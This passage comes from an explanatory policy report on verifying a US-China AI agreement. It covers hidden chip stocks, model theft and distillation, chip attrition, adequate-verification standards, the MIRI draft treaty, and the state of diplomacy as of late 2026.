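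If the project stole a model, it would not have to train one. Lohn argues that China's motives for theft are growing. When Lohn testified in April 2026, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations, so China could learn the model's capabilities only by stealing it. The developers were also more tempting targets because they had a backlog of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities.

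A thief may not need a model's weights, because a developer can train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models to American ones to talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the White House has made a similar accusation. In the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios says that some supposedly open models derive from "malicious exploitation". Once anyone has published a model's weights, a covert project can download them.

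Plan A would keep models that companies train after the deal in guarded data centres whose network connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Guards would also search people for storage devices. This could work well against theft, but it does less against distillation because the plan also makes the models available to everyone in the world. It does nothing about models that a government stole or downloaded before signing.

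The project might also discover a much more efficient way to train AI on its own. A reply to this worry under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden leaps in AI design have rarely come from projects with far less computing power than the leaders. That is a fair argument from history, but it rests on the record of human researchers. By the mid-2030s, Plan A would have millions or billions of expert-level AIs at work, and one of the lawful ones might find the method first. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement asks what would then hold the deal together. If both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly on chips that the other had not found. Restricting access to the algorithm would keep it from other groups, but not from the two governments that the deal is meant to restrain.

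The date of the deal may matter most. The forecasters consider covert projects much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has taken over coding, and in their scenario it starts about a year before that. They have since brought their forecasts forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without it.

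If they are right, a deal in 2029 would come about two years after that point. China could then have a stolen or home-made AI researcher before the pause began, and its covert project would need few human experts. It would still lack chips for experiments, which would slow it down. But the forecasters published their estimate of a decade in July 2026 for a deal that came in time, so it shouldn't be applied unchanged to a late one.

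### Why tighter limits make hidden chips more valuable

A deal restricts what a government can do with its declared chips, but the government can use hidden chips however it likes. Tighter restrictions leave fewer declared chips lawfully doing the same work, so the hidden stock becomes larger by comparison.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of an AI company that cuts its research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing power to 20%. If the company has 20 million H100e, this research falls from 13.2 million H100e to 4 million. A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e would equal 11% of the computing power used for lawful research before the cut and 38% after it. If the deal banned the research entirely, the covert project would have no lawful competitor.

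Forbidden research could also be done on chips that aren't hidden. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error in a company's reports of its chip use to about 6%. If that means 6% of all its computing power, the error for this company would be 1.2 million H100e, nearly as much as the whole hidden stock.

The forecasters think a plan that dismantles the chip supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but they worry about covert projects. Under Plan A, they say, a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage, because lawful projects would have so many more. In a world that had stopped making advanced chips, the same 100,000 might be decisive. They imagine negotiations still unfinished in 2040, when the covert project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. They don't think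 the outcome is obvious.

Mowshowitz reports that the forecasters do not recommend a full shutdown because they think such a deal would be unstable and hard to get support for. Hidden chips add to that instability, since each side would have more to fear from a small stock held by the other.

### The "dry tinder" objection

Plan A makes hidden chips less important by letting the legal stock grow. Davidson objects that this growth creates a larger danger, because if the deal collapses, governments and companies can use all those chips to race each other in AI development.

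Davidson calculates from Plan A's figures that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in computing power made an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

These speeds are probably too high. A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong points out that research needs more than computing power. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't deliver the first result any sooner. The problem remains even if the speed-up is much smaller, though, because a 25-fold increase would still leave little time to react. Kokotajlo accepts the basic problem, telling Rodriguez that a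 race after a failed deal might start with 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before.

The AI Futures Project's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's. If either side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres. Davidson doubts that a government would do this, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace between nuclear powers by stopping both from attacking, but here it would stop the injured side from enforcing the deal.

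If the two sides carried out the threat, hidden chips would become more important. Each country would have only the chips it had kept in storage, and Davidson puts China's share of the stored chips at 8%, about the same as its share before the deal. If the total matched the scenario's 200 million H100e, China would have 16 million, and a hidden stock of 1.5 million that still worked would add 9% to that.

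Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first. Hardware would stop building up and AI would improve slowly through better software, which would leave less tinder. But software leaks to covert projects much more easily than hardware does, and the hidden stock would keep its share of the world's chips. To limit leaks, Davidson suggests better security, algorithms that work only at a large scale, and software that runs badly outside the lawful projects' hardware. Davidson thinks the choice depends partly on whether governments can eliminate covert projects. A government that couldn't bound the number of missing chips would therefore have a reason to prefer Plan A's growing stock, despite the tinder.

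### How hidden chips lose their value

If no new chips reach a covert project, its share of the world's computing power falls even if all its chips keep working. At the growth rates Davidson takes from Plan A, a share of 0.75% in 2030 would fall to 0.0075% in 2033 and to less than one part in a million in 2040.

The chips also fail. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia chip lasts three to six years, which corresponds to losing roughly 20% of a stock each year. At that rate, 1.5 million H100e would fall to about 770,000 after three years and 160,000 after ten. If the same loss is applied to the earlier table, the project with 2.8 million H100e would need about six years instead of four, and the one with 1.5 million would need about 20 years instead of six. The project with 500,000 would never finish, because its chips would wear out first.

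This is good support for the forecasters' estimate of a decade, but the 20% annual loss rate may be too high. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and a covert project that couldn't get newer chips would keep its old ones for longer. The calculation also leaves out software improvements, which would let the project do more with its remaining chips. Above all, it depends on the deal's control of new chips working. A project losing 20% a year could maintain 1.5 million H100e by adding 300,000 a year, a tiny fraction of the output the scenario expects.

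The ageing of hidden chips protects best against projects that need many years, such as a state catching up with the frontier through its own research. It offers little protection against a government that already has a dangerous model and wants to run it, because nearly all the chips would still work in the first year.

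## How much missing compute a deal can tolerate

No search will find every chip, so two governments negotiating a deal would have to decide how much missing compute they could accept. Arms-control negotiators faced the same decision over missiles and nuclear tests.

### Adequate verification

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has in the past accepted a treaty as "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of catching any militarily significant violation early enough to cancel out the threat. This standard, also known as adequate verification, allows for small violations. For example, a treaty might still be worth having even if a country violated it by hiding one missile out of a thousand.

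No ledger could show that inspectors had found every chip, because the expected total is itself an estimate. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, observed in 1985 that total certainty is impossible, so governments have to ask how much evasion would matter militarily.

How much missing compute a deal can tolerate is partly a political judgement, as the test-ban talks of the early 1960s showed. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty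 a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Technical evidence limited what each side of the nuclear test ban debate could plausibly argue. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Small, scattered clusters of chips could cause a similar dispute over an AI deal. They are a real problem, but an opponent could also keep describing new arrangements that inspectors might miss. Daley expects some of these objections to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

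Asking for more inspections may not reduce doubt, because inspectors who check how a data centre uses its chips may also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Daley argues that this creates a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and critics on the other side use that doubt to demand more access.

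### Size, time and response

For AI chips, adequate verification comes down to a comparison:

*time before the hidden chips become dangerous > time to find them + time to respond*

The earlier estimates roughly imply that a covert project with 500,000 H100e would need about 13 years to do one year of the leading lawful project's work. If responding to a discovery takes a year, outsiders have 12 years to discover the project. Of the six secret weapons programmes compared earlier, outsiders discovered five within 12 years, counting Natanz from the start of construction.

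| Hidden stock | Time before it matters | Time left to find it | Past programmes found that quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | About 13 years | 12 years | 5 of 6 |
| 1.5 million H100e | About 6 years | 5 years | 3 of 6 |
| 2.8 million H100e | About 4 years | 3 years | 3 of 6 |

On these figures, a deal could probably tolerate 500,000 missing H100e. Tolerating 1.5 million, the forecasters' median estimate for a Chinese covert project, would be a gamble. Six programmes is a very small sample, and it leaves out any that nobody found. Other assumptions matter as much as the number of chips, since searchers would have far more time if the chips failed, and far less if algorithms leaked. Keeping dangerous algorithms secret would therefore let a deal tolerate many more missing chips.

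The comparison doesn't help if a government already has a dangerous model, because even a few thousand hidden chips might then be an immediate threat. No realistic search would reduce the missing compute to that level. The other country would have to offset the threat instead, for example by patching its software before the hidden model could exploit it.

A deal also needs an effective response to violations. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify what should follow detection. Daley notes that if a government discovers a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

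### Two proposals with different tolerances

Plan A accepts that some chips will stay hidden and relies on a growing stock of monitored chips to make them unimportant. But Astral Codex Ten gives the hidden chips as one reason to finish the deal's work within a decade or so. Another is that agreements break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after its suspension over Ukraine.

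Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, set far lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of AI chips with more than 16 H100e would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Running at half their rated eight-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

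Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, gather them into declared sites and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were, but clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move to bigger sites.

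The draft's appendix has a slower timetable than its main text. Monitoring would start on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100e, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 could take two years. That seems more realistic than 120 days, since a cluster of 16 H100e is about 600 times smaller than those that satellites can find fairly reliably. The researchers admit this threshold is likely to be challenging.

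Even so, the plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would leave some compute unaccounted for. In a post about covert projects, a MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring. The table applies the draft's assumptions about chip speed to both ends of that range. The limit of 10²⁷ operations is the highest in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

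| Hidden stock | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 500,000 H100e | 33 minutes | 23 days |

A covert project could therefore break the draft's training limit within about a day, even at the bottom of the range. The limit leaves some margin because the researchers set it below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, but that level falls as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability drops by a factor of three each year. If a hidden stock lost 20% of its chips a year while its algorithms improved threefold, it would still become 2.4 times as productive each year. Its productivity would fall only if algorithms improved by less than 25% a year, which helps explain why the draft restricts AI research as well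 as chips.

The two proposals differ partly because they aim to prevent different outcomes. If the danger is that a covert project overtakes the lawful ones, its share of the world's computing power matters most, and Plan A's growing lawful stock makes everyone safer. The MIRI researchers are worried about anyone building superintelligence at all, which a larger lawful stock doesn't prevent, so they argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

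Their enforcement steps are correspondingly severe. If the United States filed a complaint about a suspected hidden site in China, China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to answer it. The United States could then ask an Executive Council, initially made up of only the two countries, for an inspection. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Protective actions are a last resort, normally taken after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

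The council decides by consensus, so China could block both the inspection and the finding against it. The draft lets a country take protective actions on its own if it has credible evidence, but the blocked inspection might have been the best way to get that evidence. A government that acted without it could repeat the mistake made over Iraq in 2003.

### Deal terms that shrink or offset the residual

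The two governments could start exchanging declarations before signing a deal. MIRI's staged plan includes annual confidential disclosures of data-centre locations and capacities. Early declarations would improve the estimate of each country's opening stock and give each side grounds to question later declarations that contradicted them. The main objection is that the declarations would give each side a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under the START I treaty of 1991. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that a gradual start also gives a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

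Controlling new production would keep a state from replenishing its hidden stock. Under the MIRI draft, any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could cap annual output. China would have good reason to object to a cap, because it has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and a limit that allowed for replacements and modest growth could hold it at that share for as long as the deal lasted.

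An amnesty would let owners declare hidden chips late without punishment. The draft has something similar for private owners, whose chips governments could buy or house in monitored sites with subsidised electricity. A government might also need a way to correct its declaration, for instance if its leaders discovered that an army unit had kept a cluster. But an amnesty makes hiding chips less risky, because a dishonest government could wait until discovery seemed likely and then confess. A closing date would limit this abuse, though officials who found hidden chips after that date would have a reason to keep quiet.

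Challenge inspections would let inspectors follow up a tip. Under the MIRI draft, they would get access within 24 hours of the council's decision and could meanwhile watch the site and check vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept at most 20 inspections a year. SemiAnalysis has mapped more than 1,000 data centres in China, so inspectors who chose among them at random would visit no more than 2% a year. They would therefore need good intelligence to choose the right sites. The main objection is espionage, since a government could claim a false suspicion to get its inspectors into a military site.

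The sides could also agree in advance how to respond to ambiguous evidence. A small gap in the ledger might lead to questions, a larger one to inspections, and an unexplained one to what Daley calls "graduated consequences", such as the loss of access to the other country's market. This would make it harder for either government to ignore or overreact to a warning. But a cheater could use a published trigger to work out how much it can hide safely, and a strict trigger would often lead to false accusations. Suppose the estimate of a country's stock has a 90% chance of being within 10% of the truth, and its errors are normally distributed. An honest country would then seem to be missing more than 1% of its chips about 43% of the time, and more than 7.5% about 11% of the time. The first response should therefore be a request for records, and punishment should wait for other evidence.

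A supervised "shadow" project could help show how dangerous the missing compute is. Researchers would get as many chips as a covert project might have and see how far they could advance AI with them. The MIRI researcher who discusses this idea is undecided, because the shadow project might itself create the AI that the deal was meant to prevent.

Better monitoring of declared data centres would not reduce the amount of missing compute. Some proposals for such monitoring exclude chip tracking, describing it as an important, unsolved problem that governments would have to deal with first.

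### The same percentage on both sides

Americans mostly ask whether China would cheat, but China would have to ask the same about the United States, which has far more chips. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's customs-based estimate. If the shares stay the same until the world has the 200 million H100e in Plan A's scenario, the United States will have 144 million and China about 20 million.

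| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total stock | 144 million H100e | 20 million H100e |
| 1.5% of the stock | 2.16 million H100e | 300,000 H100e |
| 300,000 H100e as a share of the stock | 0.2% | 1.5% |

If the United States hid 1.5% of its chips, its covert project would be larger than the forecasters' median estimate for China's and would equal 11% of China's total compute. A rule that each side must account for 98.5% of its chips would therefore let the United States hide seven times as much compute as China. An equal limit in H100e would be fairer, but the American count would have to be seven times as precise in percentage terms. American officials might reject that as impossible, and Chinese officials might suspect them of using the difficulty as an excuse.

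China would start with an advantage in searching for American chips, because so much about American data centres is public. But the most useful sales records belong to Nvidia, and the American government could order the company to leave some sales out. China would have as much reason to doubt those records as the United States would to doubt Huawei's. Military and intelligence sites would probably be the hardest to open to inspectors. The MIRI draft would allow less intrusive checks there, which might be necessary to get a deal but would leave doubt about the sites where a covert project would be most likely.

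American law could slow the count too. Private companies own most of the American chips, and the MIRI researchers suggest that the government might have to move some of the chips to monitored sites by using eminent domain, its power to take private property in return for compensation.

The two governments also have different reasons to sign. An enforced tie would suit China because it is behind. Daley points out that a leader who expected a lasting advantage from winning the race would have little incentive to accept monitoring. Whether the United States signs may therefore depend less on how many Chinese chips inspectors could find than on whether American leaders think they can win and that winning would be safe.

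### Where the talks stand

Official diplomacy is much less ambitious than any of these proposals. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts a planned dialogue on AI safety among the summit's most important results. In July, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel", a modest approach that would not need a binding deal. Late that month, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

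Reuters reported in early September that the first official US-China AI talks of Trump's second term would probably take place in the middle of that month. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was expected to lead the American side, but the White House had not confirmed a meeting. The reported agenda covered AI-directed cyberattacks, the sharing of threat intelligence between AI companies, and Chinese copying of American models, but not counting chips.

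Chips were still causing friction. Pao cites a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres had exported more than $3 billion worth of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba used them. A loophole in American rules allowed the exports, so the two governments would have had to argue about whose chips these were before they could count them.

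Groups outside government were more optimistic. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, saw encouraging signs that the two countries were starting to agree that AI safety is important. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement after the September meeting.

The most recent joint work by US and Chinese researchers is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026). In it, Shih, Song and colleagues examine how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that the other side can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how both sides could come to trust research on verification tools. They stress that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies.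 The claim that a country has no undeclared chips would be among the hardest to check, because no single test could confirm it.

Joint technical work can begin long before a treaty. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a schedule and proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national exercises. As of December 2026, the United States and China still have no agreement to declare, count or limit their AI chips.
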